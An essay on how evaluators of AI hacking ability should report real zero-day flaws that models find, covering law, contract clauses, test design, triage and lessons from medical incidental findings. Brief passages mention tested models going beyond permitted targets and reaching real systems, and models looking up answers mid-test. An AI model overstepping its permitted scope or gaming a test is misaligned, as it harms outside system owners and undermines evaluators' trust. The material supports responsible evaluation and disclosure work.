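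Capability evaluations fit this definition awkwardly because the evaluator's main purpose is to measure a model, and the software is only a means of doing so. The wording is about the class of machine or service under test, so arguing that measuring models makes everyone's computers safer may not be enough. An evaluator who planned from the start to report real flaws to maintainers has a much better claim to good faith than one who only records a score. Evaluators therefore have a legal reason to report flaws as well as a moral one.

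Even a strong claim to good faith gives limited protection. The manual guides federal prosecutors and creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court. The Department of Justice said in its announcement that claiming to do research is not a "free pass" for people acting in bad faith. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the policy has no effect on civil claims under the Act, so the owner of a server can still sue. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or other countries. A presidential memorandum in August 2026 required companies to comply with the Act but created no safe harbour, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research and the law.

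In a case like the Irregular incident, an evaluator who honestly believed its test was offline would probably not face federal charges, because the Justice Department charges only people who knew the facts that made their access unauthorised. The website's owner could still sue.

Evaluators who use a publicly sold model without a contract also have to consider the developer's terms of service, which may forbid hacking. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme from HackerOne, which runs programmes through which companies invite security testing. The scheme is meant to give outside researchers more legal clarity when they test AI systems. A developer's promise would protect the evaluator from that developer, but it cannot authorise an attack on anyone else's server.

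Testers have even less legal protection when they look for hazards other than software flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports a warning by Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, that existing law covers tests of software security but needs to explicitly cover tests for other AI risks, such as harmful outputs.

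### Who owns a finding and who may report it

An outside evaluator who tests an unreleased model normally signs a confidentiality agreement, because the developer is sharing a valuable product and wants to control what becomes public. But a clause written to protect the model can also apply to a flaw the test uncovers in someone else's software.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one of them, the company's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work that the evaluator "created or discovered" by using them. The evaluator may use its work for research, but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing any of it. Read literally, an evaluator who uses an unreleased model to find a zero-day in a web server must ask OpenAI before emailing the server's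 maintainers.

None of the excerpts has an exception for danger to outsiders, and the exceptions they do have don't help much. An evaluator may disclose what the law requires, but US law rarely requires anyone to warn strangers. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, which is far too late for an unrepaired flaw. Some restrictions loosen once OpenAI releases the model, but by then anybody can use it to look for the same flaw, and the maintainer has lost the head start that an early report would have given.

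OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so its full contracts may contain such an exception. The company might also approve a report to a maintainer the same day. But evaluators shouldn't have to depend on either possibility. OpenAI's own disclosure policy lets the company contact maintainers and coordinators as it sees fit, and evaluators could reasonably ask for the same freedom.

A developer may have good reasons to object to a particular report. It may know that the finding is false or that it has already reported the flaw, and the evaluator should want to hear either. Perhaps more often, it will worry about revealing what an unreleased model can do. That worry is easy to address, because a maintainer doesn't need to know about the model. OpenAI says its own reports usually contain the flaw's impact, the affected versions, and the steps or proof of concept that reproduce it. An evaluator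 can send the same information and add that an AI system found the flaw, as Anthropic does, without naming the model. The maintainer might guess that a new model is coming, but that would do little harm compared with leaving the flaw open.

A developer can own the scores, transcripts and written assessment of its model, but the contract should state that this ownership does not let the developer control whether maintainers learn of a mistake in their own code.

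Some evidence suggests that developers will accept less control. METR, an independent evaluator, had previously needed approval for certain reports, but the companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. They could still redact their non-public information, and any company could leave without public explanation before approving the use of that information. A silent exit weakens a report about AI companies, but if a test had found a zero-day, it could leave users exposed with nobody free to warn the maintainer.

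### How Project Glasswing changed its terms

The best-documented dispute over such restrictions concerns Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview for defending their systems. Glasswing is a defensive programme rather than a capability evaluation, but its contracts raised the same question of who may pass on a flaw that an unreleased model has found.

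At first, according to Quartz, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. An Anthropic spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement (quoted in Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). The restrictions were in the agreements under which partners received the model. Partners had asked for the restrictions because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared becoming targets for attackers.

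That fear was reasonable. Most partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and a company should keep such flaws quiet until it has fixed them. The restriction is harder to defend when other organisations use the same software. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, made this point in a letter to Anthropic, printed in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He wrote that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to tell smaller ones that rely on similar systems what it had found. He wanted some vetting of the recipients, and asked OpenAI to allow the same sharing in its own programme for trusted security users.

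Anthropic announced new terms on 18 May. Partners may now share findings, tools and code at their own discretion with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they follow the norms of responsible disclosure. Gottheimer's office presents this as a response to the letter, but the dates don't fit well. Quartz reports that the letter went out on the day of the announcement, and Babu reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the change the week before.

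The new terms no longer ban a partner that finds a flaw in shared software from warning the maintainer, but they don't require a warning. Evaluators should go further and name someone who must report. They should also say who hears first, since a list running from maintainers to the media leaves a lot to the partner's judgement. Gottheimer's small hospital could protect itself before a fix exists if someone told it which feature to switch off. The warning could leave out how the attack works, so it would do less damage if it leaked.

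The change came about five weeks into a programme that had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Evaluators who wait until they find a flaw to settle permission and confidentiality will be negotiating while users are exposed.

### Clauses for the contract

After the Irregular incident, and another in which models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute went beyond their permitted targets, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with evaluators on scope, internet access, stop conditions and incident notices. The contract should cover all of these, along with terms for reporting flaws.

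| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| List the systems, accounts and networks the model may touch, and what it may use the internet for | The UK institute gave its agents internet access without telling them explicitly how they could use it |
| Say who obtains each permission, and give both parties a copy | The evaluator runs the attack, so an owner who never agreed to it may sue the evaluator first |
| Let the evaluator report a flaw in outside software to its maintainer or a coordinator without the developer's approval | Approval clauses meant to protect a model can otherwise block a warning |
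| Limit the report to what the maintainer needs, and leave out the unreleased model | This meets the developer's main legitimate objection |
| Name one party that must report, and let the other step in if it misses an agreed deadline | Each may otherwise assume the other has done it, or the maintainer may receive two reports of one flaw |
| Give the developer a short period to correct errors or remove its secrets, with no veto | The developer may know that a finding is false, but a long dispute leaves users exposed |
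| Restrict who may hold an exploit and what they may use it for | Owning the test results should not give the developer free use of a working attack |
| Set aside money for checking and reporting flaws | A small evaluator can't absorb the cost of dozens of real findings |
| Say who can stop the test and whom they must call | If a model reaches a real system, staff should not have to look for someone with authority |
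| Bar the developer from suing or withholding payment over a report that follows these terms | OpenAI already promises that payment never depends on results, and a warning to a maintainer deserves the same protection |
| Keep the right to report in force after the contract ends | The flaw remains in the software if the developer cancels the test |

A developer's in-house team has no such contract, and its members may need a manager's approval to contact outsiders. The company can put the same terms into a written policy and authorize a security officer to send reports without asking the people responsible for launching the model.

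## Designing a test that expects real findings

A contract can require an evaluator to report real flaws, but the test's design largely determines how many flaws turn up and whether anyone notices them. The most important decision is whether the model will attack software with planted flaws, old versions with known flaws, or the versions people are running now.

### Choosing the target

Planted flaws are the easiest to score, because the evaluator knows where each one is and can calculate what share a model found. Liu and colleagues planted 36 of the 110 flaws in their test of web applications. In WordPress, for example, they took a function in the administrators' area and removed the code that checks file paths. A model had to get into that area, find the function and use it to request a file outside the permitted folder. Success shows that the model can find a planted flaw, but the mistakes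 programmers make by accident may be messier and harder to spot.

An evaluator can test a model on a real flaw by "pinning" the test to an old release whose flaw the maintainer has since repaired. But the answer is then public, so a model may have read about the flaw in training or may look it up during the test. When Lee and colleagues first ran their 137 Linux tasks with internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 122. In the logs, they found models opening the exact repair or downloading the published program that triggers the flaw. Without internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 106, but Lee and colleagues had also tightened the grading, so the lost access doesn't explain the whole drop. A test on pinned versions mainly measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, not whether it can discover a flaw. That is still worth knowing because many machines run out-of-date software.

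Using more recent flaws makes it less likely that the model has seen the answers, but probably makes the test more hazardous. OpenAI worried that its model Astra already knew the flaws in an existing benchmark, so it built a new one from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Google's V8 engine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found and used two zero-days during the test. Lee and colleagues also found two zero-days in V8, but their test used a much larger set of older flaws. Astra is a stronger model than any they tested, which may explain much of the difference. The age of the flaws may also matter, because a version of V8 from last month shares more code with the current one than a version from several years ago does.

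Testing on current software is the only way to measure discovery directly, because nobody has published the answer. If the model finds nothing, though, the evaluator can't tell whether the model was weak or the program had no flaw that it could have found. If the model succeeds on the latest version, the evaluator usually has a real flaw to report.

| Target | What a success measures | What remains unclear | Real flaws found so far |
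|---|---|---|---|
| Real program with planted flaws | Finding and exploiting mistakes made for the test | Whether the model would find accidental mistakes | 18 in the final of DARPA's contest, alongside 54 planted ones |
| Old version with a known flaw | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | Whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it | Three from the 344 tasks of Lee and colleagues, one of them a duplicate; two from the 20 flaws used by OpenAI |
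| Current version | Finding and exploiting an unpublished flaw | Whether a failure reflects the model or the program | 23 in the 13 apps tested by Zhang and colleagues |

The last column is only a rough guide, because these tests used different models and numbers of attempts. Still, evaluators who can answer their question with planted or old flaws should generally do so. A test on current software produces exploits that somebody has to guard and reports that maintainers have to handle. Users benefit when those reports lead to repairs, but a search arranged with the maintainer would bring the same benefit and let the maintainer prepare for the reports.

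### FrontierCyber

Irregular argues that the strongest models have outgrown the alternatives to testing on current software. Its newest suite of tasks uses real phones, databases and other software, with their normal defences where possible. *FrontierCyber* explains that the company plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. For each task, it specifies the system, the objective and the model's starting position, including its tools and time.

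In one task, the model controls an ordinary app on a physical phone and must copy a file from the Downloads folder, which the app has no permission to read. Models looked for more privileged parts of the phone's software that they might trick into fetching the file. Irregular hides a secret value, called a flag, where only a successful attack can reach it, so it can confirm a success without knowing in advance how the attack will work.

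A flag only shows whether a model finished the task, so Irregular also plants markers to detect partial progress. In tasks that start from the phone's browser, it installs an app with a distinctive name. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a flaw. The run may still count as a failure because the model never reached the flag. An evaluator who looked only at successful runs, or who never saw the model's reasoning, would miss the flaw.

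Software changes while a test is in use, so Irregular records a dated snapshot of the tasks, software versions, settings and grading rules. It compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at about the same time. Some tasks use pinned versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately. The snapshot also helps maintainers by recording exactly which version and settings exposed a flaw.

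Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this OpenAI model solved only 19 of 197 tasks, but the flaws it found were serious. One, in a widely used open-source database server, let someone with an account that could only read certain data run commands on the machine and take over the whole database. Irregular estimates that an experienced specialist would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Another affected several current phones from a major manufacturer, even with the latest security updates. A malicious app could read, change or delete other apps' files as soon as the owner installed it. Sol also built an exploit from a fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the run began.

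Irregular reported all the flaws to those responsible. GPT-5.5, the previous model, had also found the most severe ones, so Irregular does not regard them as evidence of a new level of ability. But this makes them more urgent for the people exposed, because an attacker using the older model might have found them too. Irregular tested Sol without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers. Those safeguards would make such a search harder but not necessarily impossible. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that attackers can't find a flaw until the new model goes on sale.

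Those results are already out of date. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model solved 86 of 226 tasks on a later snapshot, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including another database flaw and one in a common browser's JavaScript engine. The strongest models have outgrown some, but not all, of Irregular's tests that predate FrontierCyber. The short exercises, each with a single objective, separate the two models less clearly. Sol solved all 22 of the harder ones at least once, and Astra solved 20. The longer attack scenarios still show a wide gap, with an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol.

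The results also suggest that evaluators can't easily predict which tasks will produce flaws. Irregular estimates each task's difficulty beforehand from features such as the program's complexity and how closely experts have already examined it. But Sol succeeded on 14% of the tasks rated Easy, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra also did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. The ratings still have some value, since neither model solved any task in the top category, Elite, but Irregular warns that an individual rating can be wrong. Evaluators should therefore prepare for real findings on tasks that look hard as well as those that look easy.

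When Irregular announced FrontierCyber, it promised a more detailed report that would cover its disclosure process, but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. In its assessments of Sol and Astra, Irregular says only that it has reported the flaws or is doing so, without giving the number of reports, the dates or the maintainers' responses. It has good reason to withhold technical details, since some of the flaws may still be open, but it could publish totals and waiting times without helping an attacker. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge how quickly it warns maintainers or how many of the flaws they have repaired.

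### Grading that catches unplanted flaws

Many automatic graders mark a new flaw as a wrong answer. The grader built by Liu and colleagues checks that an attack works, then compares the web address it used with a list of known flaws. An attack on a flaw that isn't on the list gets no credit. The researchers learned of the zero-day in ComfyUI because they also examined valid attacks that the list didn't cover.

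Lee and colleagues made their grader more sensitive by running each input on three builds (compiled versions) of the target program. The first has the known flaw, the second adds the repair for it, and the third is the latest version, with all later repairs. An input that crashes only the first build has probably triggered the intended flaw. An input that still crashes the latest build may have triggered a flaw that nobody has fixed.

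The results need interpretation because a repair sometimes leaves a closely related mistake in place, so a correct input can crash the second build too. Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge, from the output of all three builds, whether each input had triggered the target flaw. It rejected 3,486 inputs, of which only 132 had caused a genuine crash in the first build. The researchers checked all 132 by hand. They overturned 13 of the rejections and confirmed the other 119, in many cases because the crash was in the wrong part of the program or of the wrong type. An evaluator looking for new flaws should start with rejected inputs that caused genuine crashes, and 132 is few enough to read by hand.

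The V8 zero-day that escaped the sandbox was in the code for very large whole numbers, where a script could write past the end of a block of memory. The researchers developed the input until they could run any code they liked. The other V8 zero-day let a script change something after V8 had checked it but before V8 used it. Google paid no bounty for that one, although its fix added 778 lines of code, compared with 77 for the first. The flaw in SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's engine, made it treat one type of object as another, and Mozilla has fixed it.

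This method works well for flaws that crash a program. It would have missed the Home Assistant flaw, because the program kept running normally while accepting a false location. Zhang and colleagues catch such flaws with automatic checks they call probes. Each probe tests one security rule. One rule for Home Assistant is that only its own app may report where the phone is. The evaluator replays the attack on a fresh copy of the system, reads the phone's location from the server and compares it with the starting value. If the location has changed, the attack broke the rule. The attacker's claim of success doesn't count as evidence.

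In the scored runs, models exploited 18 of the 23 new flaws, and six of the 23 are now listed in the public catalogue of flaws. Every successful attack set off a probe written for that app. Zhang and colleagues also used general probes for crashes, leaked secrets and altered records, but none of these went off in the 80 successful attacks by a malicious app, so a grader that relied on them would have missed all 80.

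False alarms don't seem to be a serious problem. When the researchers replayed an "attack" that did nothing, no probe went off in any of the 25 combinations of app and type of attack. Missed flaws are more of a concern. The researchers also replayed their own working exploits for 24 known flaws, and five set off no probe. One of the five required the victim to open something the attacker had sent, which an automatic replay couldn't imitate. The other four exposed gaps in the probes.

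Writing the probes also takes a lot of time. Zhang and colleagues spent about 30 hours on each app, even with AI help. An evaluator who doesn't have time to do that for every program can start with flags, markers and a run on the latest build, and write probes for programs in which a silent failure could hurt someone, such as those that control locks.

### A findings plan for 200 tasks

Suppose an AI developer hires a small company to test an unreleased model on 200 tasks, five for each of 40 current programs. The model gets five attempts at each task, for 1,000 runs in total. Every task has a hidden flag and some markers. Everything runs on the evaluator's own machines.

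The evaluator first needs a rough estimate of how many flaws the test will find. At Sol's success rate on FrontierCyber, the model would solve about 30 of the 200 tasks, and at Astra's rate about 76. Some FrontierCyber tasks used known flaws, and several tasks on one program may lead to the same flaw, so the evaluator plans for 40 separate flaws. That estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction, but it is a much better basis for planning than assuming there will be none.

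The Bioethics Commission wanted an ethics board to approve researchers' plans for incidental findings. Many evaluators have no such board, so in this design a security lead from outside the test team approves the plan before the first run. The lead's bonus shouldn't depend on when the model launches.

**Who reads the output.** Two named security engineers read every run that captures a flag or sets off a marker, along with a random sample of the rest. If nobody has this job, the people calculating the score will check only whether each run passed or failed. A model could discover another app's name through a phone's browser, fail the task, and leave the only sign of a serious flaw in a log that nobody opens. Having two engineers keeps the work going when one is ill.

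The engineers prepare a report if they can repeat an attack on the latest release and it breaks a security rule that the program is supposed to enforce. Severity affects which report goes first, but not whether the maintainer hears about the flaw. Without a threshold set in advance, staff will argue over each case when they already know how much work a report would create, and they may be tempted to call awkward findings minor. If the threshold is too low, maintainers will receive reports of crashes that nobody has checked.

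The browser flaw that Astra found is a useful test of the wording. Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains damage from a web page, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. Under this plan the engineers would still report the flaw and explain the limitation, because someone else may already have the second one.

Before the test, the evaluator finds the security contact for each of the 40 programs and a coordinator to approach if the maintainer doesn't answer. It checks the list again in the week each program's tasks begin, because contacts change. For example, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* warns that reports meant for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are moving to a new platform. Without a current list, the evaluator may lose days looking for the right address, or an impatient employee may post the flaw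 on a public bug tracker. If a program has no working contact and no coordinator will take the case, the evaluator should drop the program from the test, because it may otherwise find a dangerous flaw that it cannot get repaired.

**How long each step may take.** The plan sets a limit for every step up to the first report.

| Step | Limit | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Read a run that captured a flag or set off a marker | One working day after the run | First engineer |
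| Repeat the attack on the latest release | Three working days after reading | Second engineer |
| Send the first report | One working day after confirming the flaw | Security lead |

A critical flaw takes priority at each step. Without time limits, warnings about findings tend to wait until the scoring is finished or the developer has launched the model, because those jobs have deadlines.

The evaluator keeps the full transcript of each run, every input the model produced and the exact software versions. Only the two engineers and the security lead can open logs that contain a working attack, while everyone else sees the scores. The developer must also let the engineers read the model's reasoning, or they will miss any marker that appears only there.

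If the evaluator keeps too few records, the engineers may not be able to work out what the model did. Zhang and colleagues had no transcript for 10 of their 124 successful runs, so they couldn't check whether the model had looked up the answer in those runs. If too many people have access to the records, anyone on the project can copy an exploit. Zhang and colleagues released their probes and test systems but withheld the models' exploits and logs.

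**How much to set aside for triage.** Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 runs need reading, at half an hour each, which takes 125 hours. Confirming a flaw, checking for duplicates, writing the report and answering the maintainer's questions might take 10 hours per flaw, or 400 hours for 40 flaws. The total is 525 hours, so the plan reserves 600. At $150 an hour, that costs $90,000, and nobody may spend that money on additional runs.

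The estimates are guesses, which the evaluator should replace with its own figures after the first few programs. It should expect many duplicates. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the 124 successful runs led to only 19 separate flaws, and three of those flaws accounted for 57 of the runs. Without a reserve, a small evaluator will probably have spent its budget on computing by the time it finds flaws. It then has to choose between sending unchecked reports and leaving real flaws unreported.

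The calculation also shows that the test could easily produce results faster than the engineers can handle them. The model might finish its 1,000 runs in a few days, but two full-time engineers need six to seven weeks to deal with the results. The evaluator can hire more engineers or slow the test down. This plan slows it down by testing about six programs a week, with all the tasks and attempts for each program run together. If the developer wants to compare two models, both attack the same programs in the same week, so the comparison stays fair even though the software may change during the test.

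A developer in a hurry to launch will dislike a seven-week test. The developer could pay for seven engineers and finish in two weeks, but it shouldn't collect all the results at once and promise to read them later.

**When to stop.** The engineers stop every run if the model contacts a machine that isn't on the permitted list. They pause new runs if any flagged run has gone unread for three working days, because the queue is then growing faster than they can handle it. Once they have used 80% of the triage budget, they start no new programs until the developer provides more money, so that they can still pay to handle flaws already in the queue.

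They also pause a program's remaining tasks if the model produces a working exploit for a critical flaw, and resume after the maintainer has received the report. Further attempts would often reproduce the same exploit. The pause may delay the measurement by a few days, and the developer should accept that in advance. Without agreed conditions for pausing, whoever wants to stop has to persuade a manager who is waiting for the score. Under this plan, either engineer can stop the test alone, but only the security lead can restart it.

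## Searching the results and confirming a hazard

The plan for 200 tasks includes paying two engineers to search the results for real flaws. Many evaluators would say this is more than they owe anyone, and they need only report the flaws they happen to notice. Medical ethicists have argued over the same point, and far fewer of them accept a duty to look for serious findings than a duty to disclose them.

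### The case for a duty to search

Koplin and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts a duty to disclose findings should also accept a duty to search for them. Researchers who disclose a finding already go to some trouble for a participant's sake, and they have the same reason to search if searching would do as much good for as little trouble.

In their example, a walker hears a cry for help from a slow river. People have drowned there recently, but local troublemakers also shout from the bank to alarm passers-by, so the chance that someone is in danger is about 50%. The walker could find out by walking a short way to a bridge where a life preserver hangs, and plainly ought to go. The example is a counterpart to their case of a swimmer whom a life preserver has an even chance of reaching. The effort and expected benefit are the same, but the walker is unsure whether anyone needs rescuing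 rather than whether the rescue will work.

A duty to rescue people can sometimes include a duty to look for them. The usual objection is that people would then have to spend their lives searching, and Koplin and colleagues accept that nobody has to search the oceans at random. But someone out fishing who hears on the radio that a cruise ship has sunk nearby ought to sail over, even with nobody in distress yet in sight, because the trip is short and will very likely lead to people who need help. An evaluator with a folder of unexplained crashes is in a similar position. It doesn't know that any particular crash is dangerous, but it has good reason to think that some are.

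Even a small chance of finding a hazard can create a duty to search if searching takes little effort. Koplin and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.7% of people carry a genetic variant on one list of serious, treatable conditions. If researchers could check a participant by pressing a button, they ought to press it for a 1-in-60 chance of saving a life. In practice, each genome requires extra analysis and sometimes counselling, so Koplin and colleagues concede that genomics researchers may not have to search yet. They expect this to change as searching takes fewer resources.

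### The case against

The Bioethics Commission concluded that researchers have no duty to look for secondary findings. Many lack the money, and putting the search ahead of the science could undermine research. The Commission did allow researchers to look for selected findings if an ethics board approves.

Miller and colleagues agree. In their view, a duty to respond to a finding that turns up does not imply a duty to look for findings, because researchers promised to carry out a study and did not promise to look after participants' health. Paying radiologists to read every scan would take money from research, and routine readings might encourage volunteers to mistake the study for a health check. Miller and colleagues accept that some dangerous conditions will therefore go unnoticed. Richardson and Belsky had argued instead that researchers who scan brains should generally have the scans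 read for signs of disease.

Koplin and colleagues answer the worry about science with another drowning-child case. A genomics researcher who stops to save the child on the way to work will delay the study, and nobody thinks the delay would justify walking past. Disclosing findings also takes time and money from research, so anyone who accepts disclosure must accept that research sometimes gives way. This is a good answer to an absolute rule that nothing may compete with the science, but the Commission doesn't need that rule. It can agree that research should sometimes give way and still think that reading every scan would take too much from it, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much research should give up.

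Wolf and colleagues argue against a general duty on the more practical ground that many researchers lack the training or the right kind of data to spot such findings. They say a researcher who is also the participant's doctor, however, must spot whatever a competent doctor would in the same data.

Their practical reason applies only weakly to tests of hacking ability. The evaluator already needs people who understand software flaws to run such a test, and the results are well suited to revealing flaws because the model's task is to break programs. The exception is more applicable to these tests. A company that tests a model on its own product already has a responsibility to its customers, so it should search the results as thoroughly as it would those of any other security test.

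Privacy is also less of a concern. Richardson, writing about ancillary care, is wary of extra screening because it intrudes further on the participant, but examining crashes from the evaluator's own copy of a program raises no such concern. The main remaining objection is cost.

### A fixed list of things to look for

Clinical geneticists have dealt with this burden by limiting what laboratories look for. The extra checks that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended in 2013 cover only a fixed list of genes. The list has grown from 56 genes to 81 through successive revisions, according to *Secondary Findings from Exome Sequencing of a Greek Cohort*. *Medically Actionable Secondary Findings from Whole-Exome Sequencing (WES) Data* dates the latest of those revisions to 2023 and lists the criteria. A gene qualifies if its harmful variants are very likely to cause serious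 disease, if people usually go a long time without symptoms, and if doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Patients can decline the results.

The recommendation covers medical care, not research, although some ethics boards have told researchers to use the list too. How often a search produces a finding depends on the patients and the version of the list. *ACMG-Recommended Actionable Secondary Findings from 1600 Clinical Exomes* describes a search of the 81 genes in 1,600 people in Türkiye, 86 of whom (5.4%) had a reportable variant. That is about three times the older estimate Koplin and colleagues cite, which was for a shorter list and a different population.

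*Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions* notes that the European Society of Human Genetics and the Canadian College of Medical Genetics both oppose routine searching and want tests kept as narrow as possible. A French society and Genomics England support searching and have drawn up their own lists. One difficulty is that doctors estimated the risk of many variants from people who were already ill, and they know much less about how often the same variants harm people who feel well.

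An evaluator can also use a short list, even though no professional body has written one for evaluators. It might check every run for captured flags, access to another user's data and crashes on the newest release, and leave the rest of the results unread. Like the College, it should add to the list as it learns which signs indicate real flaws.

### What UK Biobank found when it tried both

UK Biobank provides the best evidence on what a search achieves and whom it hurts. This health study of half a million people set out to scan 100,000 of them. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) compared two policies on the first 1,000 people scanned. Nearly all had MRI scans of the brain, heart and body, and a low-dose X-ray scan of the bones.

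Under one policy, the radiographers who ran the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist then checked the flagged scans. The radiographers were told neither to look for problems nor to avoid looking. Under the other policy, radiologists reviewed every scan. Both groups worked on scans of the same 1,000 people, and neither knew the other's opinions.

When a radiologist reported a possibly serious problem, the researchers wrote to the participant and their family doctor. They sent these participants one questionnaire about six weeks after the letter and another six months after the scan, and surveyed the family doctors at six months. Two doctors on the research team then judged whether each final diagnosis was serious, meaning likely to shorten the person's life or have a major effect on their quality of life or bodily functions. They agreed straight away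 on 172 of the 179 people.

| | Radiographers flag, radiologist confirms | Radiologists review every scan |
|---|---|---|
| People with a reported finding | 18 | 179 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 5 | 21 |
| No serious diagnosis | 13 | 158 |
| Sensitivity (share of the 21 serious diagnoses found) | 24% | 100% |
| Share of reported findings that were right | 28% | 12% |

The researchers did not follow up people whom the radiologists had passed as healthy, so if the radiologists missed any disease, both sensitivities, including the 100%, are too high. The 158 include three people whose diagnosis was still uncertain when the researchers finished. Even so, relying on what radiographers happened to notice would have missed 16 of the 21 people known to be seriously ill, including three with lung tumours.

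Nix uses the same study to argue that radiographers are unreliable, citing 66 flags of which only five were right. But radiologists then checked those flags and rejected 48, so those false alarms would never have reached a participant. Nix also describes all 1,000 sets of scans as brain scans, though they covered the heart and body too. The radiologists reported findings in the brain alone for 18 people, four of whom were seriously ill, and most of the radiologists' false alarms came from heart and body scans. The study therefore supports Nix's case about brain imaging less strongly than the overall totals suggest.

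The false alarms caused harm. Of the 170 people with follow-up information, 153 had further tests or treatment, and 133 of those had nothing serious. Twelve people without a serious condition had an invasive procedure or an operation, as did 11 people with a serious condition. About 17% of those who answered reported an effect on their own or their family's emotional wellbeing, 9% on their insurance or finances, and 6% on their work or daily activities. One participant with a serious diagnosis described feeling "mugged by medical technology".

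Yet 142 of the 145 people who answered the question were glad to know. Of the 86 family doctors who gave an opinion, 35 thought the news had done their patient more harm than good. People who have just learned they don't have cancer may well feel grateful to everyone involved, so their gratitude is weak evidence that the search helped them.

Reviewing every scan found 16 more serious conditions but produced 145 more false alarms, about nine for each extra condition found. Gibson and colleagues estimated that across 100,000 people it would find about 2,100 serious conditions instead of 500, with 15,800 false alarms instead of 1,300. They concluded that the extra findings did not justify so many more false alarms. The main argument was that a false alarm leaves a healthy person worse off, while a missed disease leaves the person no worse off than before the scan. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement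 of 100,000 participants* (Littlejohns, Holliday and colleagues, 2020) confirms that UK Biobank kept the radiographers' flagging.

Neither part of that argument works as well for software. Doctors usually have to do more tests on the patient to settle a doubtful scan, but an evaluator can settle most doubtful crashes by rerunning the program on its own machine, without troubling anyone else. A missed flaw can also leave users worse off than before the test, because the model may have written an input that triggers the flaw, and the evaluator might publish the log containing it, believing the log to be harmless.

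Evaluators could benefit from UK Biobank's method of trying both policies before choosing one. For the first few programs in a test, the engineers could read every run as well as apply their usual filter, to learn roughly how much the filter misses.

### Finding nine flaws in 759 crashes

*CyberGym* shows that a simple automatic check can test whether a model has triggered a real flaw. The benchmark uses 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, all since repaired. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on random inputs, found all of them. The model received the old code and a short description of the flaw, and had to write an input that triggered it. The attempt succeeded if the input crashed the old version but not the repaired one. Each program included sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory.

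In 759 cases the model's input also crashed the repaired version. Like Lee and colleagues, the researchers reran these inputs on the newest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. After working out the causes and removing duplicates, they had nine separate zero-days. The paper's introduction gives ten, but only nine fits the reported total of 34 for the whole project.

Koplin and colleagues discuss an objection from Jeremy Garrett, who argues that society should organise genetic screening collectively, for example through public health programmes, instead of expecting each research team to do it. Open-source software already has a similar programme, OSS-Fuzz, which has found more than 13,000 flaws since 2016. The nine flaws were in projects that OSS-Fuzz covers and had been in the code for at least 969 days on average, but nobody had reported them. Collective screening is valuable,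 but evaluators can't assume that it has already caught whatever their own tests find.

The researchers then searched for flaws deliberately. They gave two models the newest versions of 431 projects and told them to find any flaw they could. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to seven zero-days, and GPT-5 caused 56, which led to 22. Both models found four of the same zero-days, so the search added 25 to the original nine. Both models are now far behind the best, and a current model would probably produce many more crashes to examine.

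Only 1.2% of the 759 crashes led to a separate zero-day. Among the 35 crashes that still occurred when rerun on the newest version, the share was 26%. In the open-ended search it was 35%, or 25 flaws from 72 crashes. The rerun eliminated 95% of the crashes and, provided that crashes repeat reliably, discarded no flaw in the newest version. UK Biobank's filter also eliminated most of the false alarms, but it lost three-quarters of the serious diagnoses.

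The comparison makes *CyberGym* look better than it should in one respect. Its sanitizers detect misuse of memory, so a model could have bypassed a password check without triggering them. Nobody knows how many flaws of other kinds the runs exposed.

### An illustration of the cost

The rerun greatly changes how long the search takes. *CyberGym* cites research in which experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. An engineer who already has an input that crashes the program should usually need less time, so five hours per crash is a cautious guess. Suppose also that preparing the newest versions of the 60 affected projects takes half an hour each, or 30 hours in all. The hours in this table are illustrative and rest on those assumptions. Only the counts of crashes and flaws come from the researchers.

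| Method | Crashes examined by hand | Total hours | Zero-days | Hours per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every crash on a repaired version | 759 | 3,795 | 9 | 422 |
| Rerun on the newest version, then examine the survivors | 35 | 205 | 9 | 23 |
| Examine every crash from the open-ended search | 72 | 360 | 25 | 14 |

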